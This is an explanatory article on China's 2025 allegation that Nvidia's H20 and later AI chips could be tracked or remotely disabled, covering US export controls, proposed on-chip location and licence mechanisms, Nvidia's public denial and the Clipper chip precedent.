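# Suspected tracking and remote-disable functions in AI chips, and whether military users can trust them

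## AI chips, export controls and the functions in dispute

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models. It performs many more calculations at once than an ordinary computer processor and relies on fast memory close beside it. The best-known AI chips are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which began by making graphics chips for computer games. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Nvidia turned towards AI after University of Toronto researchers used its chips in 2012 to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what a photograph shows. Few companies can manufacture such chips, and since 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China.

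On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip for Chinese customers. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator was concerned outsiders could track the chip and turn it off remotely, and that Nvidia denied this. The CAC also pointed to a proposal in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require companies such as Nvidia to include technology to verify a chip's location before exporting it. The dispute matters to anyone who runs sensitive work on foreign hardware, and most of all to armed forces, which may one day need that hardware in a conflict with the country that supplied it.

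### What the maker can still influence after sale

The buyer of an AI chip depends on the maker for some of the chip's software. Each time the chip starts, it loads firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it, and it normally accepts only firmware with the maker's cryptographic signature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia GPUs, describes this process on chips running in "confidential computing" mode, which shields a customer's data from whoever operates the host computer. The driver, the program through which the host's operating system controls the GPU, unpacks the firmware image and puts it in memory along with its public keys and signatures. A small security processor on the GPU copies the image and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the firmware runs, then checks and loads a larger body of management software. An owner who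 distrusts a function in the firmware cannot simply remove it, because the chip would reject the altered version.

Nvidia typically includes this firmware in its driver releases, so a routine driver update can change what runs on the chip. Such updates are probably the broadest influence a maker keeps, but the customer still has to install them. An operator who refuses an update keeps a version that local engineers have had time to test, along with any flaws the maker has since fixed.

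Telemetry, meaning status data that a machine sends back, also depends on the customer. According to a RAND analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power consumption. These readings leave the building only if a program sends them. Nvidia's own program for this, Fleet Intelligence, uses a software agent on the host computer to stream data on power, temperature, utilisation, errors and configuration to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

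Attestation is a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the firmware it is running. Each Nvidia GPU has a unique secret key fused into its hardware during manufacture. At start-up, the chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign a report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the report contains 64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of a component. The customer's software compares the fingerprints with reference values from an Nvidia service and checks with another Nvidia service whether any of the certificates involved has been revoked.

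Attestation is useful against a third party who has tampered with a chip in a warehouse or a rented data centre, but much less useful against the maker. A successful check shows that the firmware is the version Nvidia approved, not whether that version contains anything the buyer would object to. Public documentation does not settle this either. When the same researchers scanned the control registers of an H100 in its protected mode, 1,042 fields still returned non-zero values, and they could not say what each one did because Nvidia keeps the specifications private. They considered the exposed fields a security concern and called on Nvidia to disclose what the fields do and why managing the GPU requires them.

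### Five functions that the dispute merges

People arguing publicly about the H20 have used "backdoor", "tracking" and "kill switch" almost as synonyms. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) combined four separate ideas when it summarised the CAC's complaint as a "backdoor vulnerability" that came from tracking and remote shutdown technologies.

The literature on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip or its firmware that enforce or verify a rule about the chip's use, offers more careful terms. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) and *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), two influential papers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, both treat such mechanisms as an aid to export control. In a recent commercial case, Nvidia announced in November 2026 that neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips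 mainly to rent out their computing power) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | An unintended flaw that an attacker can use | Unencrypted control data that could let an attacker on the host reorder or drop commands to a protected GPU, found by *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* |
| Hidden backdoor | A deliberate, undisclosed way for an outsider to reach or control a device | The CAC's allegation about the H20, which Nvidia denies |
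| Disclosed location check | An announced method of confirming where a chip is | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for non-US neoclouds |
| Licence-to-run | A design in which a chip works, or works at full speed, only while it holds a valid signed licence | The "offline licensing" proposal in which a chip uses up its licence as it computes, then slows or stops (CNAS) |
| Remote disable (kill switch) | A function by which someone other than the owner can stop a chip or cut its performance | The existing ability of some firms to deactivate certain chip features remotely (CNAS) |

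A backdoor differs from a vulnerability in that somebody put it there on purpose, but both can give an intruder the same access. Engineers who find a way into a chip usually can't tell from that alone whether it was deliberate. This makes it hard to prove Beijing's allegation from a technical fault alone, and equally hard for Nvidia to refute it by pointing out that all complex products have faults.

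A location check alone gives an outsider information about a chip but no control over it. In the version CNAS favours, servers in known places exchange short messages with the chip and calculate how far away it could be at most. That may be enough to show that the chip is outside China without revealing its street address or what it is computing.

A chip with a remote disable function keeps working until it receives a command, so its owner gains some protection by disconnecting it. A chip that needs a periodic licence stops when the licence lapses, so the issuer can shut it down by not renewing the licence, and disconnecting the chip may itself prevent renewal. CNAS proposed putting such a licence under the control of a hardened security module, which would also block a chip whose firmware was out of date. It argued that this arrangement needs neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back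 door. The claim about secrecy seems right, since the buyer would know the terms, but the arrangement would do little to reassure a buyer worried about depending on the issuer.

The functions can also be combined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a licence renewal could depend on the chip reporting its location or activity, so a chip might have to pass a location check to keep working. The same study says that an update might make firmware licences possible on current chips, but that they are "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a full-chip kill switch the bluntest option and argues for limits that restrict AI work without halting everything else on the system.

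Most of this is still at the design stage. In early 2024, CNAS judged that chips from the leading firms already had many of the necessary features, but that the commercial versions would not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that adequate protection would take 18 months to four years to develop.

### US controls since 2022 and the history of the H20

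In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened the rules in October 2023, extending them to some consumer GPUs and to dozens more countries that Washington suspected of passing chips on. CNAS points out that BIS also used the 2023 rule to invite proposals for chips with built-in technical limits on training large AI models, which it might then exempt. The US government was therefore openly interested in hardware controls well before the CAC complained of them, though its interest in future designs is little evidence of what the H20 contained.

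The outgoing Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026.

Nvidia made the H20 so that it could keep selling AI chips in China. The export controls had focused on processing performance, and the H20's was low. An analyst cited by Mobile World Live estimated its computing throughput at 14 per cent of that of Nvidia's high-end chip. Its strengths were memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory) and interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data).

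Washington then restricted those chips as well. MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025) reports that the government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that H20 exports to China would need a licence, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's stock-market filing (2025) said the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments.

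The block lasted about three months, until the administration let Nvidia resume sales in mid-July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the decision in Beijing. Democratic senators protested that the H20 gave China capabilities that its own chips could not. The CAC summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the reversal, when the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips.

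In August the administration announced that it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds from the permitted sales, but Fortune (2025) reported at the end of the month that no regulation had yet put this into effect. Nvidia's finance chief told investors on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licences by then, but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. Because the American terms were still unsettled, a fall in Chinese orders after July 2025 is poor evidence on its own that buyers believed the CAC.

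The rules have since loosened for some chips and tightened for others. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, and in January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were not included, Newsday noted. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that advanced chips need a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported a disagreement over whether there had been a loophole. Under the November 2026 rule, which covers use as well as shipment, exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with remote computing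 above a set threshold.

The practical weakness of all these rules is that neither the seller nor the Commerce Department has had a reliable way to know who holds a chip once it has left the exporter. Location checks are meant to provide one.

### Military users

"Military user" here means the armed forces, universities that do defence research or train officers, weapons laboratories, and contractors who work for any of these. China's military users have particular reason to suspect American chips, since one purpose of the controls is to keep advanced computing away from them. Democratic senators who opposed the H200 sales in January 2026 argued, among other objections, that the sales would help China's military.

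Secrecy is the more familiar concern. A record of power draw and utilisation could show when a laboratory was unusually busy, even to someone with no access to its files. A location check could reveal that a particular machine exists.

Military users also need their chips to keep working in a crisis. A company that loses the use of its chips for a week can rent others and seek compensation from the supplier, but a military user may be able to do neither if the supplier answers to the opposing government. Years of trouble-free service offer little reassurance, because anyone with a secret way to disable the chips would have good reason to save it for a war. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks, stops telemetry from leaving and remote commands from arriving, but it would not keep a chip running if the chip's licence expired.

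### Main events, May 2025 to December 2026

- **15 May 2025:** Members of the House of Representatives introduce the Chip Security Act, a week after a similar Senate bill.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration allows Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China.
- **31 July 2025:** The CAC summons Nvidia over the H20, and Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors.
- **December 2025:** Nvidia presents opt-in software with which customers can monitor their GPUs.
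- **December 2025 to January 2026:** Trump opens H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS adopts case-by-case review.
- **19 November 2026:** The BIS rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect.
- **30 November 2026:** Nvidia says it will require Fleet Intelligence, including location checks, from non-US neoclouds.
- **3 December 2026:** Huang answers questions about chip smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee.

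## China's case that US chips may be tracked or shut down

### The statement of 31 July 2025

China's official case against the H20 is one short paragraph, which the CAC published on the day it summoned Nvidia. The newsletter article *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) includes a full English translation. The paragraph begins by claiming that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. The CAC did not say what the problems were or who had found them, and English versions differ on how firmly it made the claim. In Geopolitechs' translation, the chips "have been exposed for having serious security issues". Xinhua, the state news agency, used softer wording in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), writing that the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks".

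The CAC gave two grounds for its concern. One was that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" features. They had, but this is weak evidence that the H20 has such features, because legislators who propose a bill requiring a feature presumably believe the chips do not have it yet. Nvidia could have a secret arrangement with an intelligence agency that Congress does not know about, but the bill would not be evidence of it.

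The CAC's other ground was that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were mature. The CAC did not name the experts. It probably meant Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House with a doctorate in physics and experience in chip design, and CNAS, because a state-linked article cited them ten days later. A company can have mature remote-shutdown technology without putting it in a product, and the CAC did not say that the H20 contained it. Caixin's summary went further than the CAC's statement by describing the technologies as built into the chip.

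The CAC required Nvidia to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material, but did not specify what material would satisfy it. The phrase covers both accidental flaws and deliberate access, so the CAC could claim some vindication even if someone found only an ordinary bug.

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its authority for summoning Nvidia. Geopolitechs identifies the likely provisions as Articles 56, 44 and 64 respectively, which allow officials to summon a company when they discover significant risks in a network or in data handling. None of them requires the regulator to publish its findings. A summons is not itself a penalty, and the possible fines were trivial for Nvidia, at most 500,000 yuan for failing to deal with a known security defect.

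The larger threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of "critical information infrastructure", a category made up mainly of government agencies and state-owned enterprises, then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and many private companies became wary of the firm. The CAC did not open such a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, but one could have had similar consequences.

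On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, had already warned in a notice that some foreign-made chips and devices might contain backdoors that let manufacturers switch on cameras or collect data. It suggested that people in key confidential positions use domestic chips and operating systems. Then, in the week before the summons, the White House published an AI Action Plan, directing US agencies to explore location verification on advanced chips.

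Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, an analysis for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, cited sources close to the CAC who said the regulator wanted to show concern that the United States might one day threaten China's security by disabling Nvidia chips remotely. Chen also thought the summons was a political signal aimed mainly at a domestic audience. If his sources were right, the CAC was warning about a risk and had not necessarily found anything in the chip, a reading that fits the published text better than most headlines did.

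### What state-linked media added

Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the commentary pages of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, posted a commentary attacking Nvidia to one of the paper's accounts on the messaging app WeChat. He included a video version and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". According to Reuters, the commentary said Nvidia must provide "convincing security proofs" to regain the market's trust. On 1 August many news organisations reported it as an attack by the *People's Daily*, but China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that it never ran in the newspaper.

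Commentary in the printed newspaper represents the leadership's consensus, while China Media Project describes Meng's post as an attack-dog tactic designed to spread on social media. The post is therefore weaker evidence of the leadership's view. Meng also put the burden of proof on Nvidia. He warned about what a security breach could lead to, but gave no new information about the H20.

On 10 August, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian followed with a longer technical article, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), which is the most detailed version of the Chinese case. Yuyuan Tantian is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Nearly all of the article's security claims are about what someone could do.

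| Claim in the article | Possibility or finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden circuit in the H20's power module could cut the power, or make the voltage unstable, after a set time or at a set temperature | Possibility | Engineering reasoning, with an imagined chip that stops after 500 hours |
| Altered start-up firmware could check location or authorisation and then refuse to run or reduce performance | Possibility | Engineering reasoning |
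| An update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could bring in a command that activates a backdoor | Possibility | More than four million developers use CUDA and need its updates |
| Nvidia's AI chips already have most of the functions that on-chip controls require | Finding, overstated | CNAS, which wrote of "many" functions |
| The H20 has about a fifth of the H100's computing power and misses a Chinese energy-efficiency standard | Finding, unrelated to security | Figures from unnamed institutions |

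The possibilities are technically reasonable. A security expert at the Chinese firm Qianxin told Yuyuan Tantian that a hardware backdoor for disabling a chip would be relatively easy to add during production, though costly, and that combining hardware and software would be more flexible. The article also notes that Nvidia sells the H20 almost exclusively to China, so an attacker could disable every H20 without harming customers elsewhere. This is one of its better arguments, because the damage to friendly users would deter anyone from using a kill switch in most products.

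Yuyuan Tantian's use of CNAS is less fair. CNAS had found building blocks for such controls in commercial chips, such as signed firmware and attestation, which customers also rely on for ordinary security. Yuyuan Tantian left out CNAS's warning that these features would not yet stop a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. That omission matters more to export enforcement than to a military user, because a smuggler tampers with a chip he expects to be controlled, while an owner who suspects nothing would leave even a poorly protected kill switch in place.

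The article also implies that Nvidia may have made a bargain. CNAS had proposed that Washington relax export controls for companies that built in the desired features, including for sales to low-risk Chinese customers. Yuyuan Tantian called the approval of the H20 worrying because of this proposal, but offered no evidence that Nvidia had agreed to anything. According to Chen, the H20 had been on sale in China since late 2023, before CNAS published the proposal. New firmware could have accompanied the renewed sales of July 2025, but nobody has shown that it did.

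### Why Beijing need not find a backdoor

China's case is much stronger without the suggestion that the chips already contain tracking or shutdown functions. A buyer has to consider what an AI chip might do over several years of service. If the supplier's government has the legal power to demand a new function, the technical means to deliver it and a declared wish to have it, the buyer has reason to be cautious even if an inspection at purchase shows that the chip is clean.

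The US government already decides whether Nvidia may sell to China, and it attaches conditions to its approval. It asked for a quarter of the proceeds from the H200, and a future licence could require particular firmware. Congress could go further by passing a law. It is much less clear whether any existing US law would allow officials to order a secret change to chips that a customer already owns. Neither the CAC nor Yuyuan Tantian named such a law, so the argument depends partly on laws that the United States might pass.

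The maker would have the technical means to track or disable a chip because it controls the signed firmware and the software around it. Yuyuan Tantian's point about CUDA is its most persuasive, since customers who want new features or security fixes must install new software from the supplier, and few commercial operators would refuse every update for several years.

Stated US aims have expanded since July 2025, when the AI Action Plan discussed using location features "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern". Like the bills then before Congress, the plan covered only location. 快科技's *芯片装追踪说关就关！美议员逼宫英伟达* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, said that by November 2026 Foster planned a bill for the following year that would require advanced GPUs to verify a licence before starting work. The system could then lock any GPU that had no licence or was in an embargoed place.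 This is one member's plan and a long way from law. Because it targets unlicensed chips, a lawfully exported H20 would presumably pass the check, but only while Washington kept its licence valid.

This argument justifies caution, especially for a military user, but it applies equally to any imported processor whose maker signs the firmware and answers to a rival government. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) notes that US officials have voiced parallel worries about products from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. Beijing can reply that Washington acted on those worries, and that China is asking for no more freedom than the United States took. That reply seems fair as a defense of a government's right to choose its suppliers, but it does not show that the allegation about the H20 is true.

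### Trackers hidden in server shipments

Two weeks after the summons, a news report gave Beijing evidence that US authorities sometimes hide devices in American hardware. Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (August 2025) cited two people with direct knowledge, who said US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips they considered at high risk of illegal diversion to China. Five other people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from the American server makers Dell and Super Micro, whose machines contained Nvidia and AMD chips.

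The trackers were separate devices, not part of the chips' circuits or firmware. Smugglers usually found them in the packaging. One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging, and some inside the servers. BIS typically takes part in such operations, Reuters' sources said, and agents sometimes have a judge's warrant and sometimes only administrative approval. US agents have used trackers this way for decades. In 1985, customs officers put one in a crate of equipment that Hughes Aircraft was exporting.

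The most useful detail for Beijing is that agents can install the devices without the manufacturer's knowledge. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia told Reuters it does not install secret tracking devices. But a manufacturer's denial, even if truthful, does not cover what officials may do to a shipment in transit. A military buyer therefore has to worry about both the manufacturer and the officials, and only the manufacturer can give it assurances about the product.

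The report is better evidence for general suspicion than for the CAC's allegation. The operations targeted suspected smuggling, whereas the disputed H20s were going to lawful customers. A tracker in a box is also little evidence that anyone can switch off a processor. And buyers could find the trackers. Two China-based resellers said they regularly inspected diverted servers for them, and a US court filing quotes one alleged smuggler telling another to look carefully. Such a search works on a crate or a server chassis, but it would not reveal a function inside a chip or its signed firmware.

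China's foreign ministry told Reuters that it was not aware of the matter. The report could have helped China's case, but the ministry said little, perhaps because a stronger response would have drawn attention to the smuggling.

### From advice on the H20 to limits on the H200

Chen expected H20 sales to China's large technology companies to stay strong despite the summons. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the chip. The guidance was strongest against using H20s for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. This is what one would expect from a government that fears foreign control of its computing, because a shutdown would do the most harm in such work.

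Later restrictions affected ordinary business much more. In September 2025 the CAC barred companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. They had been about to order tens of thousands. After President Trump allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing first told firms to pause their purchases. In January 2026 it limited purchases to "special" circumstances such as development laboratories and university research. BGR quotes a source who told Reuters that the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". By then, Chinese firms had ordered about two million H200s for the year, nearly three times Nvidia's stock.

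In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026), a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in June that Beijing had recently told domestic data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials had also told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models), but were considering allowing the H200 for advanced research and development.

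A small number of H200s did reach China in the summer. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Reuters reported in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Washington had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

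By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Beijing had still not approved imports on a large scale. Scarcity had roughly tripled the price of an eight-chip H200 server on the unofficial market in a year, to more than six million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, over the same period. These orders suggest that the companies, at least, did not expect Nvidia hardware to stop working.

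Beijing has said very little publicly to explain its handling of the H200. The two ministries that Reuters asked about the Hong Kong stockpile did not reply. 孟 (2026) reported in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应* that when a journalist asked about the stockpile at a press conference on 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said China's position on American chips was consistent and referred the question to the "competent authorities". The public accusation about backdoors concerned the H20. Applying it to the H200 is an inference, though a natural one, because Nvidia makes both chips and signs the firmware they rely on.

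The ministry was just as general about American measures. Asked on 12 November about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought H200s, it objected to what it called Washington's overstretching of national security (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). A day later, asked about US efforts to stop Chinese companies from using computing power abroad, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that China opposed the abuse of export controls (孟, *外媒称英伟达芯片出现在上海数据中心，外交部回应*, 2026). She did not mention tracking or remote shutdown on either occasion.

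Nvidia announced on 30 November that foreign neoclouds will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This comes close to the tracking that the CAC had warned of 16 months earlier, but no Chinese ministry or regulator appears to have responded publicly to the requirement in the days that followed. The closest to a response was Mao's remark on 3 December about a congressional hearing with Nvidia's chief executive. She said that she did not know the details and that China's position on US chip controls was consistent, according to 黄 and 赵's *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026).

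Beijing could cite the requirement as proof of its case, and this would have some force against anyone who dismissed location tracking as fantasy, because Nvidia now has a working tool that reports chips' locations to the US government. But Nvidia announced the requirement openly, long after the H20 went on sale. It applies to software that the operator runs on the host computer, so an H20 operator in China can see whether the software is there.

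### Security and industrial policy

The most obvious weakness in China's case is that nobody has published technical evidence of a tracking or remote-disable function in the H20. The CAC had access to as many of the chips as it wanted and to some of the world's best security researchers. If they had found a backdoor, publishing the evidence would have damaged Nvidia worldwide and helped Chinese chipmakers win customers abroad.

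Beijing's best answer is that failing to find a hidden function proves little. A circuit that waits for a particular date or voltage would do nothing during a test, and the owner cannot read all of the firmware. Intelligence services also keep some discoveries secret, perhaps to learn how an opponent would use them. These points are true, so the absence of evidence should lower confidence in the allegation without settling it. But if no test could refute the allegation, Nvidia could never answer it, whatever material it gave the regulator.

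The timing is also suspicious. The CAC complained about the H20 just after Washington allowed sales to resume, and well over a year after Chinese companies began buying it. US officials had just irritated many people in China. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth. The Chinese reply is that American policy had changed too. The location bills date from May 2025 and the AI Action Plan from July, and they would have given a regulator a new reason to ask about the H20. The summons was probably a response to both the officials' remarks and the policy changes.

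Industrial policy is a simpler explanation for much of what followed. Bresnick describes how China's leaders have wanted to end their dependence on foreign semiconductors for more than a decade, and the H20 competed directly with Huawei's Ascend chips. Technology columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted in Asia Times, argued that the Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, and that Chinese firms kept buying the American chip only for its bandwidth and CUDA support. A security warning gives firms that had not switched for price or performance a reason to do so.

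Yet Chinese producers cannot make enough chips to replace American ones. Bresnick estimates Huawei's 2026 output of its newest AI chips at 750,000, which would provide less than one per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors would produce. This helps explain why Beijing rationed the H200 instead of banning it. Officials could keep laboratories near the frontier of AI with a limited supply while reserving the rest of the market for Chinese chips.

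Some of the evidence is consistent with both a fear of shutdown and a wish to support Chinese chipmakers. A government that feared a shutdown might want companies to use Chinese chips for inference and American chips for training, because an interrupted training run can be resumed elsewhere, while a failed inference service cuts off its users at once. That split would also benefit Huawei, whose chips compete better at inference. Similarly, a rule that half of a data centre's chips be domestic would keep half of it running if an attack disabled the American chips, but it also guarantees Chinese manufacturers half the orders.

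Fear of American control is a weaker explanation for the limits on location. If a company has to keep most of its H200s outside the mainland, US rules on remote access, and now Nvidia's location checks, can reach them more easily. Beijing might accept that risk for commercial training and still want American hardware kept out of the networks it depends on at home. But if it mainly wanted to protect Chinese companies from US interference, it would be unlikely to choose this arrangement. Some observers thought Beijing imposed the January restrictions to gain leverage before Trump's planned visit in April.

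Chinese officials could fairly object that this draws a false distinction between security and industrial policy. Washington can harm a country that depends on American chips without a kill switch, by restricting exports, as the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 showed. A domestic chip industry protects against both export restrictions and backdoors, so a government that sincerely feared either would promote Chinese chips. Security and commercial motives can therefore both be real. For the same reason, China's purchasing restrictions give outsiders almost no evidence about what is inside an H20, because Beijing would have good reason to impose them even if it were certain that the chip had no backdoor.

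## Nvidia's denial and its later location tool

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, gave the company's fullest answer to the CAC in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in early August 2025, a few days after the summons. He wrote that some people suspected Nvidia's chips already contained kill switches, and that some American policymakers and commentators wanted to require them. He told both groups that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Most of the post concerns the American proposals, and Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) treated it mainly as opposition to them.

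Reber offered no evidence for his claim that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches or backdoors. He wrote that good security requires "independent validation", but cited no outside examination of the H20 or any other Nvidia chip. Nvidia would have denied the allegation whether or not it was true. The denial is still some evidence, because a false public statement about its main product would seriously harm the company if anyone exposed it.

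Reber also wrote very little about tracking, which was half of the CAC's complaint. He denied "spyware" but did not mention location checks. Four months later, Nvidia was offering customers a service that performed them.

### Reber's case against kill switches

Reber objected mainly that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, a component whose failure or capture can bring down everything that depends on it. He listed uses of Nvidia GPUs, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino games. If all of these chips accepted a shutdown command, anyone who learned to forge it could stop them, so Reber called such a feature "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Security engineers normally prefer "defence in depth", in which safeguards overlap so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the rest.

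The list makes the American proposals sound broader than they were. The Chip Security Act covered exported AI chips and required only location verification, so it would not have let anyone control an MRI machine remotely.

Nvidia's customers already face a version of the risk that Reber described. The company's chips accept firmware that carries a valid Nvidia signature, so customers depend on Nvidia to keep its signing key secret. A thief who stole the key could write firmware that disabled the chips, but would still have to get customers to install it, which would take time and give someone a chance to notice. A kill switch that accepted commands over a network would remove that obstacle, so Reber was right that a kill switch would add to the danger.

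Reber then cited as a precedent the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors that let a program read data it should not see. After researchers discovered them, governments and companies worked together to eliminate the risk. He wrote that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities and not to create them, but he did not say which law. Spectre and Meltdown were also accidents, and nobody had argued for keeping them. Supporters of on-chip controls can reply that a documented licence is different from a flaw.

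Reber said there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, and argued against controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". His argument applies to hidden backdoors, but it does not answer proposals for controls that are not secret, such as CNAS's licensing scheme.

Reber's argument about who controls a feature does apply to disclosed controls. He expected critics to point out that smartphone owners can remotely locate or wipe a lost phone. He wrote that those are optional software features under the owner's control, whereas a kill switch in a chip would be permanent and outside the owner's control. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car he has sold.

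Reber's contrast conflates who is in control with whether the control is in hardware or software. The two often go together because an owner can usually remove software. But software can still serve an outsider if the owner has to run it, and Nvidia's policy moved in that direction in 2026.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed and the White House announced in 1993. It scrambled calls but let police decrypt them through an arrangement called key escrow. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government was to hold a copy in two halves, one at the Treasury Department and one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When a call began, the chip also sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the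 chip's key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

Privacy groups and technology companies objected from the start, and few people bought the phones. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, also found a technical fault. The receiving chip tested whether the extra block was genuine with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks until one passed the test, then make an encrypted call that the police could not unlock. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

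Reber wrote that the Clipper chip's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with it, and that escrow created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. He was right about escrow, since anyone who stole both sets of key halves could have listened to every Clipper phone. But Blaze's discovery helped users escape government access and gave intruders no new way in. It suggests that smugglers might defeat a badly designed control on AI chips. That is a reason not to rely on such a control, but it is little evidence about the danger to honest owners.

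The Clipper chip also differed from a kill switch in that it threatened the secrecy of communications rather than the availability of equipment. Someone with the escrowed keys could have listened unnoticed for years. The first misuse of a shutdown command would be noticed, but by then an air-traffic radar might have stopped working.

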